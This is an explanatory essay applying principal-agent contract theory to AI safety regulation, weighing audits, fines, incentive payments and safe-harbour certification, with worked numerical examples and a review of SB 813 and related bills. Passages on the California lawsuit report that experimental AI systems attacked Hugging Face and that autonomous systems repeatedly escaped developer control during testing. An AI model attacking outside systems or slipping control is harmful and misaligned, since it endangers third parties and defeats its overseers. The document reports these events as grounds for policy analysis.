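# Audits or incentive payments for AI developers' safety effort: what the informativeness principle does and does not say

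## Moral hazard, safety effort and the informativeness principle

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest when it cannot just watch and give orders. A government faces this problem when it wants an AI company to do costly safety work that it mostly cannot see. Such work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and isolating experimental systems from the internet. The government can spend money on audits, or it can tie money to results, for example by fining the company after an accident. If it does both, it has to decide how much of each to use.

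Lawmakers are already making this choice. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would have third parties review AI companies' technology for safety. Financial incentives come through the courts. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, and California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues from the attack that safeguards were missing and asks the court to make OpenAI pay.

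### Who wants the work and who does it

The principal is the party that wants the safety work done, and the agent is the party that does it. "Agent" is used here in the contract-theory sense and does not refer to AI agents. Safety effort means the work and money a developer spends on making its models and operations safe. It is distinct from how safe they turn out to be, since a developer can have an accident despite being careful or avoid one for years despite being careless. Moral hazard arises when effort is a burden to the agent and the principal cannot see it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) traces the problem to the principal enjoying the rewards of the action while the agent bears the burden.

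Self-interest produces some safety effort without any contract, since accidents drive customers away, but it may not produce enough. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to a language model to competing firms, and finds that the company may underinvest in safety because it does not collect the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output, not catastrophes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, describes a related problem: responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims cheaply. This is adverse selection, which arises from what the principal does not know about an agent before they deal with each other, whereas moral hazard concerns what the agent does afterwards.

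The two roles recur at several levels. When the agent is an AI company, the principal may be a government, a customer or an insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), whose author works for a company that insures AI risks, analyses the insurer's case. Insurance weakens the developer's incentive to take care, and the insurer can restore some of it by monitoring the developer, leaving it to bear part of each loss, and basing the premium on that developer's own risk. When the agent is a manager or researcher inside the company, the principal is the board or whoever acts for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics Nobel, treats the relationships between regulator and firm and between board and chief executive as instances of one model.

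A signal is anything the principal observes that may depend on effort, such as an accident, a test score or an audit finding. An incentive payment is any reward or penalty that depends on a signal, such as a researcher's bonus or a company's fine, damages or lost licence. Audit intensity is how much checking the principal pays for, including how often, how widely and how deeply auditors look. Audit precision is how well the result distinguishes effort from a lack of it. More intensity usually increases precision, but even a hundred visits may add very little if the auditor sees only documents that the company selects. An early paper, *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979), made the general point that the quality of what a principal learns from monitoring depends on both the resources it commits and the monitoring technology available.

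### Holmström's model

In the standard treatment, *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström asked when imperfect information about an agent's action can improve a contract based on the result alone.

The agent privately chooses an action *a*, which can be read as effort. Effort and luck together produce an outcome *x*, measured in money. For an AI company, *x* might be the value of its products minus the harm from its accidents. The principal sees *x* but not the effort or the luck. A contract is a rule that gives the agent *s*(*x*) and the principal the rest, *x* − *s*(*x*).

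The agent's utility is U(*s*) − V(*a*), the value of its pay less the burden of its effort. U flattens out as pay rises, so the agent is risk-averse: it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. The principal's utility is G(*x* − *s*), and the principal may or may not dislike risk. The principal looks for the rule *s* and action *a* that give it the highest expected utility under two constraints:

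- **Participation:** the agent must expect at least as much utility as it could get elsewhere. (For a regulated company, "elsewhere" would mean another market or jurisdiction.)
- **Incentive:** *a* must be the action that the agent would pick for itself, faced with the rule *s*.

If the principal could see *a*, it could drop the incentive constraint. It would demand the right action, punish any other, and share the risk in whatever way suited both parties. Economists call this outcome first-best. Holmström proves that the parties do strictly worse when effort is hidden. Pay has to depend on *x* to motivate the agent, but *x* depends partly on luck, so a risk-averse agent has to bear unwanted risk. The extra pay it needs for bearing that risk is the risk premium.

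To find the best rule, Holmström follows the economist James Mirrlees and treats the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes. Let f(*x*, *a*) be the probability density of outcome *x* under effort *a*, and fₐ the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. Within the limits that the parties' wealth sets, the best payment at each *x* satisfies

G′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) / U′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ · fₐ(*x*, *a*) / f(*x*, *a*)

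The left side of the equation is the value of one more dollar to the principal divided by its value to the agent. This ratio of marginal utilities rises with the agent's pay, because a better-paid agent values the next dollar less. On the right side, λ is the multiplier on the participation constraint and μ is the multiplier on the incentive constraint. If μ were zero, the ratio would be constant, which is the condition for ideal risk-sharing. With a risk-neutral principal, that means a flat wage. Holmström proves that μ is positive, so pay departs from ideal risk-sharing, and the term fₐ/f determines at which outcomes it does so and by how much.

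That term, fₐ/f, is the proportional change in the probability of an outcome when effort rises slightly. It is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and zero where effort makes no difference. Holmström reads it as a measure of how strongly the outcome inclines an observer to infer that the agent did not take the assumed action, with bonuses and penalties set in proportion. He concedes that this reading is not quite accurate, because the principal in the model can already work out what a rational agent will do under the contract. He also gives a more literal reading, in which the size of fₐ/f is the ratio of the incentive gained by moving pay at that outcome to the risk-sharing lost.

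When the agent can only make an effort or not, the likelihood ratio serves the same purpose. It is the probability of a signal if the agent made the effort, divided by its probability if the agent did not. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), shows that the best contract pays a bonus when the ratio is above one and imposes a penalty when it is below one, and that both grow with the strength of the evidence.

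Holmström's example is a machine repairman whose effort sets the average time before the machine breaks down. The time it actually runs is *x*. In the numerical case, if the owner could see the repairman's effort, the repairman would choose effort 1 for a flat wage of ¼. When effort is hidden, the owner's best option is to pay (*x* + ½)²/4, which is 1/16 if the machine fails at once and rises the longer it runs. The repairman's effort then drops to ½. A combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls from ¾ to 9/16, so information about the repairman's effort could be worth at most 3/16.

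### Adding a signal

Now suppose both parties also observe a second signal *y*, such as an auditor's finding. The payment rule keeps its form, with f(*x*, *y*, *a*) in place of f(*x*, *a*). If fₐ/f differs between two values of *y* at the same *x*, the best payment differs too.

Holmström's Proposition 3, now known as the informativeness principle, turns this into a theorem. A signal *y* has value if and only if *x* is not a sufficient statistic for the pair (*x*, *y*) with respect to *a*. "Value" means that some contract using both signals makes both parties strictly better off than the best contract on *x* alone. "Sufficient statistic" means that the joint density splits into two factors,

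f(*x*, *y*; *a*) = g(*x*, *y*) · h(*x*; *a*)

with effort in only one of them. Once the principal knows *x*, the odds of seeing any particular *y* no longer depend on effort. Jiang, in *Models of agency problems*, a set of lecture notes, gives the plainest case: *y* is *x* plus random noise, a blurred copy of something the principal already has. Holmström's lecture has a less obvious one. A householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions.

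The first half of the proof covers a signal *y* that adds no information about effort beyond what *x* provides. At each *x*, the principal can replace the payments that vary with *y* with one sure payment that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent's incentives stay the same because effort doesn't affect the odds of *y* given *x*. A risk-averse agent accepts a sure payment below the average of the varying payments, so the principal saves money or at worst breaks even.

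If the signal *y* does add information about effort, the values of *y* at a given *x* can be sorted into two groups so that fₐ/f is higher in one than in the other. The principal can then raise pay slightly in the high group and cut it in the low group, keeping average pay at that *x* unchanged. This adds risk, but if the change is small enough, the agent's loss from that risk is negligible relative to the change; Jiang calls the agent "locally risk-neutral". Effort now raises the agent's expected pay by more, because it shifts probability towards the high group. However noisy *y* is, the better incentives outweigh the added risk for some adjustment, though it may be tiny, and the principal can give the agent part of the gain. Holmström concludes that "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

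The repairman example shows the value of an additional signal. Suppose the machine can also fail through a component that the repairman does not control, with average life *k*. If nobody can tell which part failed, μ is *a*³(1 + *a*/*k*)². If the parties can tell, it is *a*³(1 + *a*/*k*). Holmström takes the lower figure to mean that a given level of effort is cheaper to induce. When the two parts last equally long on average, so that *a* = *k*, the extra information halves μ from 4*a*³ to 2*a*³. For the same running time, the repairman now earns more if the other component failed. He still earns more the longer the machine ran, even when the other component failed, because each hour his own part runs without a breakdown is evidence of care.

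The signal in this example is about luck and doesn't let anyone observe the repairman's effort any better. Holmström's theory treats information about luck and information about effort the same way, because knowing about luck makes it easier to infer effort from the outcome. An investigator who traces an AI incident to a flaw in another company's software therefore supplies a signal in the same sense as an auditor who inspects the developer's own safeguards.

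### An accident record and an audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year if it makes the safety effort and a 2% chance if it does not. An audit passes 90% of developers that made the effort and 30% of those that did not. For a given level of effort, the audit result is independent of whether an accident happens.

| What the principal observes | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Likelihood ratio |
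|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |
| Accident | 1% | 2% | 0.50 |
| No accident, audit passed | 89.1% | 29.4% | 3.03 |
| No accident, audit failed | 9.9% | 68.6% | 0.14 |
| Accident, audit passed | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.50 |
| Accident, audit failed | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.07 |

Almost every year ends without an accident, so a clean year provides almost no evidence that the developer made the effort. An observer who started at 50% confidence that it had would move to 50.3% after a clean year, to 75% if the developer also passed an audit, and to 13% if it failed one. The best contract treats a developer that had an accident but passed its audit better than one that had a clean year but failed its audit, because the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

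Fining failed audits can motivate safety effort with a much smaller fine than fining accidents. Suppose safety effort costs $10 million a year and the developer cares only about its average profit. If the government fines only accidents, effort lowers the chance of a fine by one percentage point, so the fine has to be $1 billion to make effort worthwhile. If it fines failed audits instead, effort lowers the chance of a fine by sixty percentage points, and a fine of about $17 million is enough. The larger fine also works only if the developer has $1 billion to lose. Economists call a limit on what the principal can take from the agent limited liability.

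The gap is as wide if the government can pay the developer but never take money from it. Dütting and colleagues explain that in this case, with two actions and a risk-neutral agent, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. Without the audit, that outcome is a clean year. The reward has to be $1 billion, and the government pays out $990 million on average for effort that costs the developer $10 million. With the audit, the outcome is a clean year and a pass, and the reward falls to about $16.8 million and the average payout to $14.9 million. The developer's rent, which is the average payout minus the cost of its effort, falls from $980 million to about $5 million.

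The California case contains something like a real *y*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of autonomous systems during testing but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If the allegation is right, the investigation produced information that nobody could have worked out from the public record. It is less clear what that information shows about effort, because a high internal count can mean weak safeguards or a thorough search for failures, and the likelihood ratio depends on which explanation is more common.

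### Whose result it is, and what it assumes

Holmström established the informativeness principle in 1979, before his joint papers with Paul Milgrom, which dealt with other questions. Their 1987 paper was about why simple linear contracts can be optimal, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) was about how to pay an agent who has several tasks. Steven Shavell shares the credit for the principle. His paper *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (Shavell, 1979) reached a related result independently and appeared in the same issue of the *Bell Journal of Economics* as Holmström's. Shavell proved that an informative signal has value but, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, not the converse, that an uninformative one has none. Harris and Raviv published a less general result in the same year.

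The theorem rests on several assumptions, some of which fit AI companies poorly. One is that the agent is risk-averse. Harris and Raviv show that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, because the principal can let such an agent bear the whole result, and the agent will then choose well. An individual researcher is presumably risk-averse, but Trout considers firms typically risk-neutral. If so, the case for auditing them has to rest on something else. The obvious candidate is limited liability, as in the invented example, where the audit saved a great deal of money even though the developer was risk-neutral.

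The parties must also be free to write any contract they like. Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help if they limit themselves to a narrow class of contracts, for instance for administrative reasons. A fixed penalty per offence, such as the $2,500 per proven violation that California seeks from each defendant, is a restriction of this kind.

The contract also has to use the signal, because in Holmström's model *y* has value only by changing what the agent is paid. An audit report that affects no bonus, fine or licence has no value in the model, though it may do good outside it by revealing faults. The theorem treats an audit as a reason to pay more or less, so it does not directly support auditing instead of paying.

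Finally, the result assumes that the signal is free. Holmström writes that any informative signal has positive value "if costlessly obtained and administered into the contract". Real audits require auditors' wages and engineers' time, and they may expose trade secrets. A principal can economise by investigating only after a bad outcome or by choosing at random whom to check, and Holmström notes that both methods still yield an informative signal. Whether the savings justify the lost information depends on how much the signal is worth, which, as Holmström says, Proposition 3 does not show.

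## The view that audits can replace payments

The value of an audit can be calculated in a simpler model than Holmström's, in which the developer is risk-neutral and the principal can pay it but not fine it. Hidden effort then costs the principal only the rent, which is the expected pay beyond what would compensate the developer for its effort. The case for treating audits and payments as substitutes starts from the fact that a better audit reduces this rent, so the principal can pay less for the same work.

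### How a better audit lowers the payment

Let safety effort cost the developer *c*. The government pays a bonus *b* if the developer passes an audit and nothing if it fails. The developer passes with probability q₁ if it made the effort and q₀ if it did not. It expects q₁*b* − *c* from working and q₀*b* from not working, so it works only if

q₁*b* − *c* ≥ q₀*b*, which means *b* ≥ *c* / (q₁ − q₀)

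The smallest bonus *b* that induces effort is therefore the cost of effort *c* divided by the gap between the two pass rates. A developer that makes the effort collects the bonus with probability q₁, so the government pays q₁*c*/(q₁ − q₀) on average. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves the developer a rent of q₀*c*/(q₁ − q₀), or q₀*b*. The developer could expect to collect this same amount without making the effort, so it will make the effort only if it keeps at least that much after the cost.

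Suppose, again with invented numbers, that effort costs $10 million and that a developer that makes the effort passes 90% of the time.

| Chance of passing without effort | Smallest bonus ($m) | Average payment ($m) | Rent ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 60% | 33.3 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 0% | 11.1 | 10 | 0 |

If the government replaces an audit that 60% of careless developers pass with one that only 30% pass, the average payment falls from $30 million to $15 million. The government should buy the better audit if the extra cost is less than $15 million.

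Improving a bad audit saves far more than perfecting a good one. Cutting a careless developer's chance of passing from 80% to 60% saves $60 million, while cutting it from 30% to zero saves $5 million. The rent equals *c*/(L − 1), where L = q₁/q₀ is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and it depends on the audit only through L. It is very large when L is barely above one and falls quickly as L rises.

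Even with a perfect audit, the average payment is still $10 million, because it has to cover the cost of the work. So in this model audits can replace the rent but not the whole payment.

A government that can impose fines doesn't need the bonus, since a fine of the same size for failing works as well. The weaker audit needs a fine of $33.3 million, so it cannot motivate a developer that has only $20 million to lose. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), a survey of the theory, describes both effects of a limit on payments. Some levels of effort become impossible to induce because payments cannot vary enough, and others become expensive because the agent earns a rent. The survey also gives an example of an upper limit, the European Union's rule that a banker's bonus may not exceed fixed pay.

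The $15 million is a saving for the government, not for society as a whole. If the government would have bought the effort either way, the developer does the same work under both audits, and the better audit moves money from the developer's shareholders to taxpayers while using up auditors' time. The gain is more than a transfer when the government would not have bought the work with the weaker audit. Suppose the effort is worth $20 million to the public. With the weaker audit, the government won't pay the $30 million required, so the work isn't done, even though it costs only half of what it is worth. With the better audit, the government pays $15 million and gets the work, provided the upgrade costs less than $5 million.

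### Choosing the mix

The model above compares two given audits. *Monitoring versus incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2001) lets the principal choose both how precisely to monitor and how strongly to reward. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent's liability is limited. The principal monitors less precisely and uses stronger incentives if the liability limit is looser or monitoring costs more. To get more effort, the principal monitors more precisely, strengthens incentives, or does both. In some cases the cheapest way is to weaken incentives and monitor much more precisely.

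Suppose the government can now take up to $20 million from the invented developer if it fails the audit, perhaps out of a deposit. With the weaker audit, the difference between passing and failing still has to be $33.3 million, but the government can split it into a bonus of $13.3 million and a penalty of $20 million. The average payment falls to $10 million and the rent disappears. The better audit would now save nothing, so the government keeps the weaker one and uses the larger gap in pay. Even without a deposit, it makes the same choice if the better audit costs more than $15 million extra.

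A numerical example illustrates the result about weaker incentives. Suppose the better audit costs $20 million more than the weaker one, and ignore the deposit. If the safety effort costs the developer $10 million, the weaker audit is cheaper overall, at $30 million against $35 million, and the bonus is $33.3 million. If the government wants a bigger safety programme that costs the developer $16 million, it would pay $48 million on average with the weaker audit. With the better one, it would pay $24 million plus $20 million for the upgrade, or $44 million in all, so it switches and the bonus falls to $26.7 million. The government gets more safety work with a smaller bonus because the rent grows in proportion to the cost of the effort and the price of the audit does not.

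The working-paper version, Demougin and Fluet's *Monitoring versus Incentives* (1997), had the subtitle "Substitutes or Complements?", and the published results support a mixed answer. When the liability limit or the price of monitoring changes, monitoring and incentives move in opposite directions. When the principal wants more effort, both may rise. (Models with a risk-averse agent and linear pay make more of the second possibility.)

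For AI developers, the argument depends on how much they can lose. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay a very large fine, so limited liability is a reason to audit it closely only if the law caps the fine or the harm could exceed the company's wealth. The economic model better fits a start-up with a capable AI system and little money.

### Large fines and rare checks

A principal can also do the reverse, checking less and punishing more. The classic source is Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Catching offenders requires spending on police and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money. A large fine with a small chance of detection can therefore deter as well as a small fine with a large chance, and at lower cost.

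In the audit model, the government audits a developer with probability *p* and fines it *F* if it fails the audit. Effort lowers the expected fine by *p*(q₁ − q₀)*F*, which has to be at least *c* for the developer to make the effort. The government can halve the frequency of audits without changing incentives if it doubles the fine.

The table compares Holmström's two ways of reducing the number of checks, random audits and audits after a bad outcome. It uses the better audit and the earlier accident rates (1% a year with effort and 2% without), and effort costs $10 million throughout.

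| Rule | Share of careful developers audited each year | Smallest fine that works ($m) | Average fine on a careful developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everyone, fine failures | 100% | 16.7 | 1.67 |
| Audit one in ten at random, fine failures | 10% | 167 | 1.67 |
| Audit one in a hundred at random, fine failures | 1% | 1,667 | 1.67 |
| Audit after an accident, fine failures | 1% | 769 | 0.77 |
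| No audits, fine every accident | 0% | 1,000 | 10 |

If the government audits developers after accidents, it needs less than half the fine it would need with random audits of the same share of careful developers. An accident is weak evidence of carelessness, so these audits focus on developers who are more likely to fail them. They also protect careful developers from bad luck, since those developers pay an average fine of $0.77 million, compared with $10 million if the government fines developers for every accident. But accidents are rare, so a fine that depends on one has to be very large. The government could use smaller fines if it audited after near misses, which happen more often.

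Holmström argues that an arbitrarily low probability of checking is enough to make the agent do the work if the check is very precise and the penalty can be very high. The precision is essential when the agent dislikes risk. With a precise check, an agent that did the work will almost never fail, so the penalty exposes it to hardly any risk.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed the standard objections to huge fines. Their 1979 paper on the probability and size of fines considers people who dislike risk. For them, a rare and ruinous fine is worse than paying its average amount for certain, so the best policy may be a more moderate fine with more frequent checks. In the table, a careful developer pays the same average fine under all three rules that involve no accident, but under the rarest checks that average comes from one careful developer in a thousand paying $1.67 billion.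 The usual reply is that a company with many shareholders should be close to risk-neutral. That is probably true of the shareholders, but the managers who decide how much safety work to do may lose their jobs over such a fine.

Limited wealth is a harder objection, because raising a fine above everything the developer owns adds no deterrence. To deter a developer with $167 million to lose, the government must audit it at least one year in ten. A weaker form of Becker's argument still works, in which the government sets the fine at the limit of the developer's wealth and audits just often enough to deter. In 1991 Polinsky and Shavell found that if wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders, because a government that audits often enough to deter poorer ones can deter the richest without taking everything they have. Governments can also try to raise the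 limit by requiring insurance or threatening to withdraw permission to operate.

A careful developer in the example still fails one audit in ten, and a fine it would face whether or not it took care gives it no reason to take care. The government could reduce mistaken fines by fining only developers that fail two independent audits. A careful developer would fail both 1% of the time and a careless one 49% of the time. If the government audits everyone, the fine has to rise from $16.7 million to $20.8 million, but the average fine on a careful developer falls from $1.67 million to $0.21 million. The second audits add to the government's costs, although only developers that fail the first audit need one, and the two audits are independent only if the second auditor doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. A government that wants to rely on rare checks and heavy penalties therefore has to spend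 some of what it saves on making each check more precise.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In AI policy, the clearest proposals to replace payments with audits are for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability if it meets a stated condition, in this case passing an independent audit. Liability is an incentive payment that depends on accidents, and the safe harbour replaces some of that payment with a better signal of safety effort.

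California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this trade. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing that April, describes the March text, under which the Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would be an affirmative defence in a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, so it would defeat the claim even if the plaintiff proved negligence. The only exception would be for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

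Supporters argued that certification would prevent harm, whereas lawsuits only respond after it occurs. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents the bill as a voluntary process that rewards early cooperation and gives developers predictability. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman conceded that some risk would remain but said the system would carry "less risk than the industry standard".

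Supporters can draw a better argument from the model than any of these. Suppose a safe harbour exempts certified developers from damages, while uncertified ones pay after every accident. Without the safe harbour, effort lowers a developer's yearly chance of paying damages from 2% to 1%. With the safe harbour and the better audit, a developer pays only if it has an accident and failed its audit, so effort lowers the chance from 1.4% to 0.1%, a drop of 1.3 percentage points instead of one. The safe harbour strengthens the incentive to take care because a careless developer is much less likely to qualify for it.

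With the weaker audit, the result reverses. A careless developer passes 60% of the time, so its chance of paying damages is only 0.8%, and effort lowers that chance by 0.7 percentage points. On these numbers, the safe harbour helps only if the audit fails more than 55% of careless developers. The dispute over SB 813 is therefore partly about how good the certifiers would be. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected them to be poor, arguing that certifiers competing for business would have reason to lower their standards and that the Attorney General might lack the capacity to oversee them.

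Even a good audit would not resolve the committee's other objections, one of which concerned effort after certification. The calculation treats effort as a single decision that affects both the audit result and the chance of an accident, but a developer also chooses how carefully to monitor a model after it is certified. An affirmative defence removes liability for those later choices, and the committee expected developers to take a "check-the-box" approach and do only the minimum required.

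The defence also protected people nobody had audited. In the committee's example, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on public streets anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. Under the informativeness principle, this is a mistake, because the developer's certificate carries no information about how carefully the company behaved.

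The safe harbour also rewards developers at the expense of injured people, who lose their claims. This cost does not appear in the government's budget. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, argued that no special defence was necessary because a court can already consider whether a defendant followed a meaningful safety standard, and can disregard one that is too weak. Business groups had different complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet wanted the state to build on established standards bodies.

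At that hearing the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the resulting May text, under which a court would presume that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could rebut this with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The presumption covered only developers, so the fleet owner in the committee's example would have lost the protection.

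The bill stalled in 2025 and came back the next year with a different design. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the redesign removed the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January version, which would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, a proposal that was later dropped. By June the bill had two tiers of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for best practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records support from the Omidyar Network, which praised the flexible, market-based approach, and an objection from the Chamber of Commerce that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI.

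Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations, as the certifying bodies are now called. No developer has to hire one. The original trade survives only in a sentence on lawsuits over harm from AI, which makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to the Consumer Attorneys' position, and it resembles Holmström's contract more than the safe harbour did, since a court can weigh the audit together with the accident and whatever else it learns. But the sentence covers only the fact that an audit took place, not its result, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give that fact, so a developer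 deciding whether to volunteer for an audit can't know how much protection it would give.

### Other versions of the trade

Legislators in other states have proposed stronger protection than California enacted. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes an Ohio bill as introduced in December 2025. The court would presume that the defendant was not liable if a licensed organisation had verified the model and the injury came from a risk that the verification covered. To overcome that presumption, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that misconduct of a kind listed in the bill caused the injury. The list does not include ordinary negligence, so a careless developer that had dealt honestly with its verifier could keep its protection. A Minnesota bill, HF 4544, contains a similar presumption, according to the legislative tracker track.mn.

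The Ohio bill handles effort after certification better than California's first version did. A developer can lose the presumption through misconduct such as recklessness, misleading the verifier, failing to tell it about newly discovered risks, or failing to carry out corrections it ordered, so the developer has to keep cooperating to stay protected. The bill also ties the protection to particular risks, so a cybersecurity audit doesn't excuse a failure in child safety, for example.

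Other lawmakers require audits instead of offering legal protection in exchange for them. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the same of large developers. By mandating audits, lawmakers get the signal without giving up the incentive payment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework built on mandatory federal evaluation before release, and treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other duties. The evaluator in that framework could not block a release, so a bad result would have little effect unless it had other consequences. The Center for Democracy and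 Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

The closest example of audits replacing payments altogether is a White House commitment that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. It centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Audits with no bonus or penalty attached have no value in these models. Such a commitment could still work if customers, investors or insurers read the findings and acted on them, because they would then be supplying the incentive payment.

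## The view that audits and payments should rise together

An audit with no payment attached has no value in these models. Many economists think an audit becomes more valuable as the payment grows. In their view, a principal that ties larger payments to an agent's work should also measure that work more precisely, and a principal that gets a better measure should offer larger payments. The usual argument comes from a model in which the agent dislikes risk and there is no limit on what it can lose.

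### The linear model

Suppose a company's board wants its head of safety to put in effort *e*. An auditor gives the safety programme a score *z*, which equals *e* plus noise with mean zero and variance *V*, so a precise audit has a low *V*. The board pays α + β*z*, where α is a fixed sum and β is the incentive strength. Effort costs the head of safety ½*ce*², so each extra unit costs more than the last. In their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom trace this model to their 1987 work.

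In the standard version the noise follows a bell curve, and the manager's aversion to risk, *r*, is the same at every level of wealth. Uncertain pay is then worth its average minus half of *r* times its variance. The variance of β*z* is β²*V*, so the manager values the job at

α + β*e* − ½*ce*² − ½*r*β²*V*

An extra unit of effort raises average pay by β and costs the manager *ce*. The manager works until these are equal, so *e* = β/*c*. The last term, ½*r*β²*V*, is the risk premium.

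The employer has to cover this premium to fill the job. *Paying for Performance*, a set of textbook chapters on incentive pay, describes a custodian whose pay depends on the company's share price. The custodian has almost no influence on the price, so the pay is close to a lottery ticket, and the company would have to add a lot of money to get the custodian to accept it. A large AI company that pays an individual safety researcher in shares has the same problem.

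The board sets α just high enough for the manager to accept. If a unit of effort is worth *p* to the board, its gain before paying for the audit is *pe* − ½*ce*² − ½*r*β²*V*. Replacing *e* with β/*c* and choosing the β that makes this as large as possible gives

β = *p* / (1 + *rcV*)

With a perfect audit, *V* is zero and the manager receives the full value of each unit of effort. Noise, risk aversion and costly effort all reduce β below the full value.

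In *Incentive Pay*, a set of lecture slides, MacKie-Mason (2008) illustrates the informativeness principle by adding a second indicator that is correlated with the noise but does not depend on effort. For a safety audit, this might be the average score of other companies, which falls when the auditor's tests get harder. The board should adjust the manager's score for this indicator, using the weight that minimizes the remaining noise. If the correlation is 0.5, this removes a quarter of the variance. By the formula for β, the board should then make pay depend more strongly on the adjusted score, so in this model new information is a reason to strengthen incentives.

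### The monitoring intensity principle

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied this reasoning to the monitoring budget in their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*. Their monitoring intensity principle, as MacKie-Mason summarises it, is to spend more on improving monitoring when incentives are stronger. Cutting *V* by one unit lowers the risk premium by ½*r*β², so the board should spend on precision until the marginal cost of reducing *V* equals ½*r*β². Because β is squared, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 makes each unit cut in *V* 78% more valuable.

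As an example, let *p* = 1, *c* = 1 and *r* = 2, with money in units of $10 million. An audit with variance *V* costs *k*/*V*, so halving the variance doubles the cost. The monitoring rule becomes *k*/*V*² = β², and combining it with the formula for β gives β = 1 − 2√*k*. The table shows the effect of reducing *k* from 0.04 to 0.01. The middle column holds effort at its old level.

| | *k* = 0.04 | *k* = 0.01, effort held at 0.6 | *k* = 0.01, effort chosen freely |
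|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive strength β | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise *V* | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Effort *e* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value of the effort ($m) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Cost of the effort ($m) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Risk premium ($m) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average pay ($m) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Audit bill ($m) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Board's gain ($m) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

When auditing gets cheaper, the board buys a more precise audit and strengthens incentives. Changing both is better for the board than changing only one. The next table gives the board's gain at the lower audit price for each combination of the old and new settings.

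| | Old audit (*V* = 1/3) | Better audit (*V* = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Old incentives (β = 0.6) | $2.70m | $2.95m |
| Stronger incentives (β = 0.8) | $2.37m | $3.20m |

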